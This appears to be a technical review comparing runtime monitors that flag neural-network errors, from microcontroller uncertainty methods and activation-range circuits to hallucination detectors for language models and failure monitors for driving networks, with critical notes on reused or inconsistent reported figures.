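Lamaakal and colleagues say only that their smaller board has less than a megabyte of flash and tens of kilobytes of RAM. If it is the same type of board that QUTE used, it has 64 KB of RAM, which is too little for the CIFAR-10 version of SNAP-UQ, which needs 85 KB.

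SNAP-UQ reports a higher AUROC than QUTE for detecting errors: 0.90 against 0.87 on digits, 0.94 against 0.91 on speech, and 0.87 against 0.86 on CIFAR-10. It also reports raising an alarm sooner than softmax confidence after corrupted inputs reduced accuracy, with a median delay of 24 predictions against 42 on digits and 41 against 67 on speech.

However, the AUROC figures that the SNAP-UQ study gives for other methods seem to come from the QUTE study by Ghanathe and Wilton. All 42 values, including those for QUTE, match to two decimal places. The digit network in the SNAP-UQ study was 99.0% accurate on clean images, while the one in the QUTE study was about 91% accurate. New tests on a much more accurate network are very unlikely to have produced the same figures. If the SNAP-UQ study reused the older figures, SNAP-UQ's lead may partly reflect a more accurate base model.

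### TCUQ: consistency over time

Inputs from a sensor usually change gradually. If a microphone picks up the same word in several overlapping recordings, the network's output should stay roughly the same, and rapid changes suggest that it is unreliable. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2025), in *TCUQ*, store a short history of 16 images or 20 sound recordings and compare the current input with those one, two and four steps earlier. The monitor computes four numbers:

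- how far the output probabilities have moved, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions
- how much the network's final features have changed
- the share of the three earlier labels that differ from the current one
- how low the current confidence is, using the same formula for m as SNAP-UQ

If the current label is "left" and the earlier ones are "left", "stop" and "stop", the share of differing labels is 2/3. A logistic formula with weights fitted on a small labelled set combines the four numbers into an uncertainty U, and the monitor then computes

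r = 0.7U + 0.3(1 − C)

The monitor rejects an answer if the score r is among the highest 10% of recent scores, unless it has reached its 15% rejection limit. The threshold adapts without labels, so if a lens fogs up and stays that way, high scores become normal and the threshold rises. The monitor may then go back to rejecting about one answer in ten, even if half the answers are wrong. It may also reject about one in ten on an easy stream, where nearly all the answers are right.

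The four signals suit video and continuous sound better than the benchmark datasets. If CIFAR-10's unrelated photographs arrive in random order, even a perfect classifier's label matches a given earlier label only about 10% of the time, so a change of label doesn't indicate a problem.

Three of TCUQ's signals need only the output probabilities, so a version without the feature comparison could monitor a black-box component that returns probabilities. As published, however, TCUQ also uses temporary exits when training the base model.

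TCUQ's reported results are close to SNAP-UQ's. Its AUROC for detecting errors was 0.88 on digits, 0.92 on speech and 0.87 on CIFAR-10. Its savings relative to deep and early-exit ensembles are less clear, because the paper gives different figures in different places. The next table lists them. The abstract's figures are for microcontrollers in general, and the others are for the larger board.

| Part of the TCUQ paper | Less flash | Less time |
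|---|---|---|
| Abstract | about 50–60% | about 30–45% |
| Opening of the results | 38–62% | 29–43% |
| Section on the boards | 18–29% | 22–27% |
| Calculated from the measurements | 28–38% | 29–43% |

The measurements support the abstract's claim about time but not its claim about flash memory. On the smaller board, TCUQ's speech program was 17% smaller than the deep ensemble's and 41% smaller than the early-exit ensemble's, again smaller reductions than the abstract suggests.

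By the same measurements, TCUQ added about 1 ms and 5 to 12 KB of flash to the base model on the larger board, which is plausible for a method that keeps a short history and does simple arithmetic. But the speech version of the study's default five-member deep ensemble took only 1.5 times as long as one network, when about five times would be expected.

### One group behind two of the methods

QUTE comes from the University of British Columbia in Canada, but the same five researchers in Morocco developed both SNAP-UQ and TCUQ, so those two methods do not provide independent support for each other. Their reported timings also differ. For the speech network running without a monitor on the larger board, the TCUQ study reports 22.9 ms and the SNAP-UQ study reports 60 ms.

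Some results in the TCUQ paper also closely match those in the QUTE paper. The program sizes it reports for TCUQ are all within 1% of QUTE's, although TCUQ stores a history instead of extra heads. To test TCUQ's temporary exits, Lamaakal and colleagues trained a network with and without them on photographs in 200 classes. The F1 and negative log-likelihood they report, including the margins of error, are identical to those Ghanathe and Wilton report for QUTE with and without weight copying. Separate experiments on different methods would be very unlikely to agree that closely.

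None of the three papers independently replicates another's results. SNAP-UQ includes a comparison with QUTE, but the identical AUROC figures suggest that it was not a new test. Lamaakal and colleagues have published code for SNAP-UQ, so other researchers could measure it on the same boards, with the base model compiled in the same way.

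## Monitors that only read activations

SNAP-UQ trains small networks to predict a layer's activations from those of the previous layer. A simpler monitor records what the activations looked like on the training data and compares each new input's activations with that record. It needs no extra passes or output heads and doesn't change the base model's weights.

### What reading activations costs

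The simplest record is the range of each monitored unit's values. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) describes running the training data through the trained network and storing each monitored unit's lowest and highest value. Checking a new activation takes two comparisons. Computing that activation in a 3 × 3 convolution with 64 input channels takes 576 multiplications, so the check adds well under 1% to the arithmetic.

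The monitor in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) stores activation patterns in abstract form and warns if a new pattern is not similar to any stored one. A common version keeps one bit per unit, for on or off, which saves memory according to *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024). Monitoring several layers means the engineer doesn't have to pick the best one, but it adds computing time.

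Reading a few layers may be enough to detect harmful faults. *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection* (Geissler, Qutub and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor that adds up the activations in each channel, takes percentiles of these sums and compares them with stored limits. For YOLOv3, two or three percentiles from two layers detected harmful faults almost as well as 825 percentiles from 75 layers. The monitor added as little as 0.3% to the computing time.

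The comparisons may take almost no compute, but moving the activations to the monitor takes time and memory. Some activations may also be inaccessible because the inference engine has merged layers. NVIDIA's *Engine Tools and Debugging* warns that marking a particular value for inspection can prevent some of this merging and slow the network down. Exposing the value as an ordinary output requires memory set aside in advance. For one large image network, *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) reports that using all layers instead of only the last took 12.4% more memory and 11.1% more time on average.

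### TERMon: a circuit that checks eight numbers

Sateesan and Dushku (2026), in *TERMon*, put the comparison into a separate circuit beside the network. Their base model classifies CIFAR-10 photographs with 84.0% accuracy. For each photograph, the circuit receives eight numbers:

- the mean and standard deviation of the input image
- the mean activation and the share of zeros in the first convolutional layer
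- the largest activation in the first fully connected layer
- the highest output probability, its lead over the second-highest, and the entropy

Each of the ten classes has its own range for each number, taken from training images that the network assigned to that class. The monitor can therefore flag an image whose numbers would be normal for a dog if the network classifies it as a cat. The ranges leave out the most extreme values, so that the eight checks together should flag about 1% of ordinary images.

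The circuit turns these range checks into pattern matching. Suppose there is one feature with whole-number values, and two classes. The range is 2 to 5 for cats and 4 to 8 for dogs. The circuit uses four thresholds, one just below each range and one at the top of each, which gives 1, 3, 5 and 8. It writes a 1 for every threshold that the feature exceeds and a 0 for the others, so a value of 6 becomes 1110. Each class has a stored pattern, in which a question mark accepts either digit:

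| Class | Range | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2 to 5 | 1 ? 0 0 |
| Dog | 4 to 8 | 1 1 ? 0 |

The code 1110 fits the dog pattern but not the cat pattern, because its third digit is 1. The monitor accepts the output if the network's answer is "dog" and flags it if the answer is "cat".

The real circuit has 20 thresholds for each of the eight features, so it turns every image into a 160-digit code, which it compares with all ten class patterns at once. The thresholds and patterns take up only 720 bytes, and in the tests the coded check always agreed with a direct comparison of the original numbers. Detection depends on placing the thresholds exactly at the ends of the ranges. With evenly spaced thresholds, the detection rate for one harmful fault fell from 66.6% to 2.0%.

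On an FPGA, the monitor uses 3,733 logic cells, about 7% of the total, and no block memory. It reaches a decision in two clock cycles, or about 15 nanoseconds at the highest clock speed. The estimated power is 151 mW, six times the typical power of QUTE's smaller microcontroller board. The circuit's activity accounts for 47 mW of that, and the chip presumably draws the rest whenever it is on.

The two cycles don't include computing the eight features. In the prototype, the board's ordinary processor does this, and Sateesan and Dushku do not say how long it takes. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of the overhead in hardware. It describes counters that collect activation statistics inside a neural-network chip, and a small detector that uses these statistics to find corrupted weights. Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues estimate that the system makes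 each run about 10% slower, or 6.3% with only 20 counters, and adds about 3% to the energy and under 4% to the chip's area. Some of their statistics are more complicated than TERMon's, so TERMon's features might add less overhead.

### Good at broken networks, poor at strange images

The next table gives the share of outputs TERMon flagged. The corrupted weights are stored as 32-bit numbers, and the weather and contrast changes are at their highest severity.

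| Situation | Outputs flagged |
|---|---|
| Ordinary images, sound network | 1.03% |
| Corrupted weights, accuracy unchanged | 1.0–1.1% |
| Corrupted weights, accuracy down by 50 to 74 points | 66.5–100% (average 88.1%) |
| Low contrast | 76.2% |
| Fog | 15.3% |
| Photographs of house numbers | 13.6% |
| Images altered to deceive the network | 1.3% or 16.1%, depending on the method |

Geissler and colleagues offer an explanation for this pattern. They found that harmful memory faults typically make a few activations enormous, while noise or blur shifts many activations slightly. A check on the largest activation therefore catches these faults easily. Low contrast is an exception among the image changes because it directly lowers the standard deviation of the pixels. Checking that value alone caught 82.4% of the low-contrast images, and a monitor can compute it without access to the network.

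A corrupted weight stays corrupted, so the monitor has many chances to detect it. TERMon raises an alarm if it flags at least two of the last three outputs. If the flags are independent, even the harmful fault with the lowest flag rate triggers an alarm within twelve outputs at least 99% of the time. A healthy network triggers a false alarm in about one of every 3,200 three-output windows, or roughly every five minutes at ten outputs a second. Requiring four flags out of six would reduce this to about one false alarm every ten days. But consecutive camera images resemble each other, so in practice false alarms would probably come in clusters.

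The evidence on faults is also weaker than it looks in the table. The ten harmful versions of the network come from only three sequences of random errors. Random errors hardly lowered accuracy when weights were stored as 8-bit integers, a common format on small devices, so Sateesan and Dushku could not test detection in that format. With 8-bit floating-point weights, TERMon flagged every output of the harmful versions, but all of these contained invalid numbers, which a program can find without such a monitor.

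### An unusual state can be harmless, and a normal one wrong

TERMon's base model gets 16% of ordinary test images wrong, but the monitor flags only about 1% of ordinary images. Even if the model were wrong on every flagged image, the monitor would catch only about 6% of these errors.

The normal data includes difficult photographs, so the normal ranges include low confidence and high entropy. Images of house numbers produce similar values. Entropy alone separated them from ordinary images with an AUROC of 0.836, but at a 1% false-alarm rate it detected only 2.8% of them.

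Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, tested how many of a network's errors a monitor could catch by rejecting unfamiliar inputs. They simulated a perfect detector, which rejects every unfamiliar (out-of-distribution) image and accepts every familiar one. In 18 tests, the unfamiliar images showed classes the network had not been trained to recognise, so all its answers to them were wrong. The detector caught all of those errors, but in at least half the tests it missed more than 7% of the network's errors overall, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images. When the unfamiliar images were blurred, pixelated or brightened versions of familiar ones, the detector missed a larger share of errors and also rejected many correct answers.

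Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors, including Outside-the-Box, which stores ranges of activations. Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of errors but did not have the highest recall for unfamiliar images, so an engineer who wants to catch errors can choose the wrong monitor by comparing that recall.

They also found an easy way to improve range monitors by leaving out the training images that the network misclassifies. One network misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images, but even a few outliers can widen a range a lot because it depends on the most extreme values. Leaving out the misclassified images raised the average share of errors caught by a simple version of Outside-the-Box from 75% to 77%, while precision stayed at 68%.

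### TRIM: learning which activations precede a missed object

A monitor can learn to predict errors directly if its training data include examples of them. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) trains such a monitor for CenterPoint, which detects objects in 3D from a laser scanner's distance measurements. The monitor looks for missed objects, which are hard to catch by scoring individual boxes because a missed pedestrian may have no box.

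TRIM reads the activations of two early parts of the detector, which have a total of 384 channels. For each channel it computes the mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles, giving 1,920 numbers per frame. A small network takes the numbers from four frames, half a second apart, and estimates the probability that the detector has missed something in the latest one. In training, a frame counted as an error if any road user within 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side had no matching box within 3 metres.

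The tests used 6,019 frames of real driving, of which 15% contained a missed object. "Distance from error-free frames" measures how far a frame's activation statistics lie from the 50 most similar error-free frames in the training data.

| Monitor | AUROC | False-alarm rate at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|
| Detector's confidence | 0.436 | 95.7% |
| Distance from error-free frames, three layers | 0.617 | 87.4% |
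| Trained on errors, one frame, three layers | 0.679 | 82.6% |
| Trained on errors, one frame, two layers | 0.686 | 81.8% |
| TRIM, four frames, two layers | 0.704 | 75.9% |

The distance score and the first trained monitor use the same 3,200 numbers from a single frame. The distance score measures only how unusual those numbers are, while the trained monitor learns from labelled errors, which raised the AUROC from 0.617 to 0.679. Adding earlier frames helped less. Reading a third, later layer took more computation and lowered the AUROC.

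The detector's confidence did worse than guessing. Yatbaz and colleagues think this is because frames with missed objects tend to contain more objects, and the highest confidence in a crowded frame is usually higher. TRIM may therefore have partly learned to recognise crowded scenes. They did not compare it with a monitor that only counts detected boxes, which would have been useful.

TRIM is too unreliable to trigger a fallback by itself. Based on the published rates, about 18% of its alarms would be real at 95% recall, compared with 15% if it raised an alarm on every frame. Yatbaz and colleagues present it as an additional signal for a larger safety system.

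Its final network has about 419,000 parameters and takes 0.159 ms to run on an ordinary processor. Computing the statistics for three layers takes less than 1 ms on an RTX 5090, a fast desktop GPU. Neither figure includes the time to extract the activations or move them between processors, and there are no measurements on a car's computer. Percentiles may be slower on a small chip because they require sorting or counting, while a mean needs only a running total.

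### LEX: an error margin for each cluster

*XAI-Driven Confidence Estimation for OOD-Resilient Runtime Prediction* (Sanad, Sikal and colleagues, 2026) describes LEX, a monitor for a network that forecasts how many instructions per second a program will execute. The computer uses these forecasts to choose a suitable processor core and clock speed. LEX gives each forecast its own error margin.

LEX uses an embedding e, the list of 32 numbers that the base model's second layer already produces. It describes the training embeddings as a mixture of N bell-shaped clusters, with density

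p(e) = Σₖ πₖ · 𝒩(e; μₖ, Σₖ)

where πₖ is the share of cluster k, μₖ its centre and the matrix Σₖ its shape. For each cluster, LEX stores the error that 90% of the training forecasts stayed within. In use, it finds the most probable cluster for the new embedding and looks up the margin. If the forecast is 2 billion instructions per second and the margin is 3%, the interval runs from 1.94 to 2.06 billion. The system can ignore the forecast and use a cautious policy if the margin is too wide.

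Across four experiments with programs absent from the training data, the intervals contained 92% to 96% of the true values, with an average of about 94%. In the first experiment, the average margin was 2.87%. Applying the largest training error as the margin for every forecast captured 99% of the values, but that margin was 20.28%. The abstract's figure of about 17% tighter bounds seems to be the difference in percentage points; the margin is about 86% narrower. A single margin that covered 90% of training errors captured only 47% of the new values.

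On new programs, LEX's intervals surprisingly contained more of the true values on average than the 90% its margins aim for on the training data, possibly because new programs often fall into clusters with wide margins. Some results were much worse than the average. For the test program canneal, the intervals contained fewer than half of the true values when the experiment included both types of processor core.

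LEX can assign a wide margin to a familiar state. The program ocean_cp stayed mostly within a few known clusters, but forecasts in those clusters had always been poor. Its average error was 1.22%, compared with under 0.3% for the most predictable programs. A monitor that checked only for unusual activations would probably not flag it.

Sanad and colleagues call the overhead negligible but give no measurement. Based on the published layer sizes, the base model needs about 155,000 multiplications per forecast. Comparing the embedding with 128 clusters, the number they selected, adds roughly 70,000 to 130,000 if each cluster has a full matrix. That is trivial for a 24-core desktop processor making a forecast every 100 ms, but not negligible relative to the base model. The clusters would also need about 290 KB at four bytes per number, which is more than the flash memory on QUTE's smaller board.

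LEX has a weakness with unfamiliar inputs because it identifies only which cluster is most probable. Suppose two clusters have centres at 0 and 10 and the same width. If an embedding at 100 must belong to one of them, it almost certainly belongs to the second, so LEX gives it that cluster's margin, however narrow. Softmax has the same problem when it compares only known classes. The density p(e) would be extremely low at 100, so LEX could use it to reject such inputs with almost no extra work, but the published method does not.

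## Language models: repeated answers or hidden states

LEX uses 32 numbers that its base model computes anyway. A monitor for a language model can likewise read the model's hidden states, which are the activations that each layer computes for each token (a word or part of a word). This saves much more computation than it does in LEX, because a language model needs a forward pass for each token it generates, or about 100 passes for a 100-token answer. Reading the hidden states adds almost nothing to that. A developer who sees only the text usually has to generate more answers and compare them, and each one takes as much computation as the original. White-box monitoring therefore takes less computation than black-box monitoring here, which reverses the usual order.

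### Entropy over meanings

The same fact can be worded in many ways, so an answer can be improbable as a string of tokens even when there is no doubt about its meaning. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" share the probability among them. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore group answers by meaning before they measure entropy:

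1. Sample several answers to the same question, ten in most of their experiments. The random choice of tokens makes the answers differ.
2. Take each answer in turn and compare it with one answer from each existing group. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question. A second language model makes this judgement. An answer that matches no group starts a new one.
3. Estimate the probability of each group Cₖ and compute the entropy:

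semantic entropy = −Σₖ P(Cₖ) log₂ P(Cₖ)

The standard version estimates P(Cₖ) from the probabilities of the answers in the group. A discrete version uses the share of answers that fall in the group, so it needs only the text of the answers. It worked about as well as the standard version.

Suppose someone asks which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets. Of ten answers, six name KRAS G12C, which is correct, three name KRAS G12D and one names something else. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so

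semantic entropy = 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 1.30 bits

Ten answers with the same meaning would have an entropy of 0 bits, and ten with different meanings would have 3.32 bits. If every wording counted as a separate answer, the entropy could be 3.32 bits in both cases.

Like altered-input queries to a classifier, this method checks whether the output stays the same, but it repeats the question unchanged. It targets what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so another random draw might produce a different one. It cannot detect an error that the model repeats every time, such as a common misconception in its training data. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) combines semantic entropy with the token probabilities of the sampled answers, but still finds consistently confident errors hard to identify.

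The method can also group answers incorrectly. One model, asked when a television service was launched, sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. The method put these answers in separate groups and flagged a confabulation, although the answers agreed.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790. Entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning reached 0.691, and a classifier trained on hidden states to predict whether the answer was correct reached 0.687.

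### Predicting the entropy from a hidden state

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict whether semantic entropy would be high. For each training question, they generate one ordinary answer and store a hidden state h from one layer. They then sample ten more answers and compute the semantic entropy. A threshold divides the entropies into a low and a high group, placed so that the values in each group lie as close as possible to their group's average. The probe learns a list of weights w and a constant b:

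P(high entropy) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Training requires no correct answers, only questions. In use, the probe needs neither the ten samples nor the second language model.

The hidden state can come from the end of the answer or from the last token of the question. The state from the question predicted entropy only slightly less well, and it lets a device decline a question before generating anything.

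Probes can learn shortcuts, so Kossen and colleagues tested theirs by giving the language model a passage that contained the answer to each question. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's entropy estimates also fell, although it had never seen such passages in training. But on one set of biomedical questions, Kossen and colleagues suspect the probe did well partly by recognising yes-or-no questions, whose answers have few possible meanings and so tend to have low entropy.

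### A score from attention

When a language model computes a new token, attention weights control how much information it takes from each earlier token. Every layer has several attention heads, each with its own weights. The forward pass already computes these weights, whereas ThirdEye's attention maps need gradients.

Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* that a few attention heads usually give a lot of weight to the token just before the new one, but much less when the new token is wrong. For example, when asked what Henry VIII holds in a portrait, one model answered with a falcon instead of gloves and a dagger, and one head's weight on the preceding token dropped sharply at "falcon".

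Their method, RAUQ, picks the head in each layer that gives the preceding token the most weight on average over the answer. Let aᵢ be that head's weight on the preceding token when the model generates token i, and pᵢ the probability of token i. The confidence cᵢ is

c₁ = p₁
cᵢ = α pᵢ + (1 − α) aᵢ cᵢ₋₁

An answer of N tokens then has the uncertainty

u = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln cᵢ

in that layer. The final score is the highest u among the layers in the middle third of the network.

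For example, suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, with attention weights of 0.6 for the second and 0.1 for the third. With α = 0.2, their confidence values are 0.90, 0.59 and 0.21, which gives u = 0.73. The last two tokens are equally probable, but the third gets a much lower confidence because of the drop in attention. Because confidence carries forward, low confidence in one token can also lower the scores of those after it.

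Vazhentsev and colleagues set α to 0.2 for models trained only to continue text. For models tuned to follow instructions, the kind a phone assistant normally uses, they set α to 0.9 and replace pᵢ with a score based on the entropy over the whole vocabulary. Attention then contributes at most about a tenth of a typical token's confidence, so RAUQ is mostly a token-entropy score on these models.

RAUQ needs no training or labelled answers. Its average performance ranked first or second in each of question answering, summarisation and translation. It did slightly worse than trained monitors on data like their training data, but on other data it did much better on average.

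### The cost of a 100-token answer

Consider an invented model with 3 billion weights stored at 4 bits each, or 1.5 GB. It has 28 layers, hidden states of 3,072 numbers, and 24 attention heads per layer that share eight sets of keys and values. Keys and values are numbers that the model caches for each token so that it need not recompute them. With 128 numbers in each key and each value, the cache grows by

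2 × 28 × 8 × 128 = 57,344 numbers per token

At two bytes per number, the cache takes 115 KB per token, or 11.5 MB for a 100-token answer. Parallel samples can share the cache for the question, but each needs its own cache for the answer.

The table is based on ten samples in addition to the answer the user sees. Grouping ten answers takes 9 comparisons if they all agree and 45 if they all differ, and each comparison requires running the second model twice.

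| Monitor (invented example) | Tokens generated | Extra model runs | Extra working memory | Extra storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 100 | none | almost none | none |
| Semantic entropy | 1,100 | 18 to 90 | 115 MB, with samples in parallel | second model, 0.75 GB |
| Semantic entropy probe | 100 | none | about 6 KB | about 12 KB |
| RAUQ | 100 | none | about 48 KB | none |

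The storage figure for the second model assumes 4-bit weights and 1.5 billion parameters, the size Farquhar and colleagues give for the smaller of their options. A developer could use the base model for the comparisons instead, which saves that storage but makes each comparison slower.

The probe needs 3,072 multiplications per answer, while the base model needs roughly 3 billion per token. RAUQ can choose the heads only after the answer is complete, so it has to keep the attention weights of every head in the middle layers until then. Fast attention software often computes these weights in blocks without saving them, so an engineer might have to modify the software.

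Time is likely to be a bigger problem than memory for semantic entropy. If a phone generates ten tokens a second, a 100-token answer takes 10 seconds, and generating ten more samples one after another takes another 100 seconds. Generating them in parallel could be much faster, since a small device often spends most of its time reading the weights from memory, and it can use each read for all ten samples.

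Vazhentsev and colleagues measured running time on an H100 data-centre GPU. An ordinary answer from an 8-billion-parameter model took 1.16 seconds on average. Semantic entropy raised this to 6.40 seconds and RAUQ to 1.17 seconds. A method that compares sampled answers by their shared words, without a second language model, took 6.11 seconds, so generating the samples accounts for about 95% of semantic entropy's added time.

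These compute figures apply to answers that make one claim. Answers in Farquhar and colleagues' main tests averaged 96 characters, perhaps 25 to 30 tokens. A 100-token answer is closer in length to the short biographies they tested separately, which contained about seven factual claims each. A language model extracted the claims from each biography and wrote questions that each claim might answer. The base model then answered every question three more times. Even with only one question per claim, seven claims require 21 extra answers, though shorter ones, plus the runs needed to write the questions.

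### Inside and outside the training domain

Kossen and colleagues compared their semantic entropy probes with probes trained on whether answers were correct. On the kinds of questions used in training, average AUROC differed by less than 3 percentage points, and which probe scored higher depended on the model. On question sets absent from training, the semantic entropy probes scored 2 to 11 points higher. Full semantic entropy, which isn't trained on any question set, did better still.

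*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested many monitors on newer models under the same conditions. The table shows average AUROC, in per cent, over eight question-answering datasets. Perplexity is a score based on the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. SelfCheckGPT measures how often sampled answers contradict the main one. Both sampling methods used five samples. The trained probes were trained on part of the same dataset they were tested on.

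| Monitor | Llama 3.1, 8B | Llama 3.2, 3B | Qwen3, 8B | Qwen3, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 76.0 | 71.2 | 66.6 | 67.2 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 73.7 | 69.8 | 62.6 | 62.9 |
| Semantic entropy | 62.5 | 66.0 | 59.0 | 58.7 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 81.0 | 65.8 | 64.8 | 72.9 |
| Probe trained on correctness | 81.0 | 76.0 | 80.9 | 74.0 |

Perplexity needs no extra answers, yet it outperformed both sampling methods on all four models. Sampling did better on some other tasks. For example, on mathematics problems with the 3B model, SelfCheckGPT scored 76.6 and perplexity scored 66.6.

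Semantic entropy did far worse on the newer benchmark than in the 2024 study by Farquhar and colleagues. Using five samples instead of ten may explain part of the drop, and so may the different questions. Farquhar and colleagues provoked confabulations by leaving out the passages that came with some of their questions, while the newer benchmark includes reading comprehension and multiple choice. A probe trained to predict semantic entropy also beat it by 18 points on one model, which is odd. The probe may average out some of the noise in five samples, but 18 points seems a lot to gain from averaging.

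Another reason for caution is that none of the more than 500 AUROC values in Li and colleagues' main comparison is below 50%, although dozens are just above it. Some nearly useless monitors should have fallen below 50% by chance. The benchmark may have reversed scores that ranked answers the wrong way round, which would make weak monitors look better than they would be in use.

The trained probes may also lose their advantage on unfamiliar tasks. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, examined a dataset that mixes question answering, summarisation and writing text from structured data. One model made unsupported claims in 86% of the texts from structured data and in about half of its other answers. A rule that flagged all the texts from structured data and nothing else had an AUROC of 0.712,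 and a semantic entropy probe had 0.714. The probe may therefore have learned little more than to recognise the task.

Dubanowska and colleagues then trained probes on this dataset and tested them on another. The AUROC of a simple linear probe fell from 0.795 to 0.514, and that of a small neural network fell from 0.749 to 0.552. Both had learned from labelled errors. Semantic entropy probes might transfer better, as they did for Kossen and colleagues, who tested transfer only between sets of factual questions.

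### Small and compressed models

A brief search found no measurements of running time, memory or energy for semantic entropy, its probes or RAUQ on a phone or small embedded board. There is some evidence on how well the sampling methods detect errors in models small enough for such devices.

In *Does the Ranking Hold?*, Mittal and Mittal (2026) tested two 3-billion-parameter models, compressed to 4 bits, on a cloud GPU. They used five samples per question.

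| Monitor | AUROC, Llama 3.2 | AUROC, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, one answer | 0.718 | 0.887 |
| Shared words among samples | 0.836 | 0.873 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.691 | 0.892 |

Mittal and Mittal conclude that the ranking of monitors reverses between the two models. But the models answered only 12 and 5 of 200 questions correctly, so a few answers could change the order. The 95% interval for semantic entropy on Llama runs from 0.50 to 0.86. Still, the results suggest that a developer could try comparing the words in sampled answers before adding a second language model, at least for short answers. This saves storage but little time, because the base model still has to generate the samples.

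Compression also matters for probes. *Grounding Probes* (2026), which checks whether answers follow from the documents supplied, notes that each of its probes works with only one model, layer and numeric precision. Engineers should therefore compress the model before training the probe. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) points out that earlier work largely overlooked hallucination in compressed models.

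### When the interface returns only text

A probe needs hidden states, and RAUQ needs attention weights and token probabilities. An app developer who uses a provider's closed model may not have access to any of these, even if the model runs on the user's own device.

In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) tested Apple's on-device model, which has about 3 billion parameters, on a laptop through the interface that Apple offers developers. When asked, the model's stated confidence averaged about 99%, and these ratings separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Answer length had an AUROC of 0.680 on mathematics problems but only 0.513 on factual questions. Agreement among five sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.789 on mathematics problems and 0.749 on factual questions.

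Pandey and colleagues then withheld answers when the samples disagreed. On 103 factual questions, this blocked 54 of 59 wrong answers but also 20 of 44 right ones. The system answered only 28% of the questions, and the share of wrong answers among those it gave fell from 57% to 17%. Pandey and colleagues expect batching to make five samples take less than five times as long as one, but they give no timings.

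Farquhar and colleagues faced the same restriction with GPT-4. They could not access its token probabilities or hidden states at the time, so they could run discrete semantic entropy but not the standard version or the hidden-state classifier.

When an interface does not expose a model's hidden states, *Grounding Probes* feeds the finished text to a separate open model and reads that model's hidden states instead. The open model only has to process the text, which is much faster than generating new answers, but a phone would need room for a second language model. The method also cannot measure how much the original model's answers would have varied. The provider could make this workaround unnecessary by running a 12 KB probe itself and returning one extra number with each answer.

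## Does access to internals add information?

A probe can predict a network's errors well from its internal activations (its "latent space"), but a classifier trained on the network's outputs might do just as well. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested this on two driving networks in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*. LaneSegNet turns images from a car's seven cameras into a map of the nearby lanes, and VAD plans the car's path for the next three seconds.

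Their argument depends on the difference between marginal and incremental predictive value. The marginal value of the internals is how well they predict failure on their own. The incremental value is how much they improve a monitor that already uses the outputs and other visible information:

incremental value = AUROC(outputs and internals) − AUROC(outputs)

Suppose a planner makes most of its mistakes in sharp turns, and one of its activations is high whenever it plans a sharp turn. The activation predicts failure well, so its marginal value is high. But the planned path already shows the turn, so its incremental value is zero.

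Comparing two separate monitors does not measure how much one adds to the other. If both have an AUROC of 0.80, combining them will help much more if they catch different failures than if they catch the same ones. *Conditional probing* (2021), which measures what a network's internals reveal beyond a baseline, makes a similar distinction. It uses the term "baselined probing" for training one classifier on the internals and another on the baseline, then taking the difference between their results.

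### The same classifier with and without internals

Advani and colleagues built four kinds of monitor:

1. A density score measures how unusual the internals are compared with those on the training data. It compresses them to 128 numbers and, like LEX, describes the training data as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters. Calculating the score requires no labelled failures.
2. A small neural network learns from labelled failures to predict errors from the internals.
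3. Another learns from the same labels but uses the outputs and, for VAD, the state of the vehicle.
4. A combined monitor receives the inputs of both.

For LaneSegNet, the internals are image features and a feature map of the road seen from above, averaged over large areas and compressed to 576 numbers. The output monitor uses 167 numbers computed from the predicted lanes, such as their confidence, length and curvature. A frame counts as a failure if the predicted lanes are on average more than 0.5 metres from the real lanes they match.

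VAD's internals are 512 numbers from the last stage before it produces a path. Its output-and-state monitor has only 24 inputs: twelve coordinates for the planned path, nine numbers for the car's own state and three for the navigation command. This monitor is black-box, although training it requires recorded drives with labelled failures.

The table gives AUROC on drives that the researchers did not use for training.

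| Base model and failure | Internals | Outputs and state | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaneSegNet, lanes off by over 0.5 m | 0.780 | 0.825 | 0.811 |
| VAD, path off by over 2 m on average | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| VAD, over 1 m off sideways after 3 s | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| VAD, final heading off by over 10° | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| VAD, within 1 m of a road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | – |
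| VAD, touches the road boundary | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

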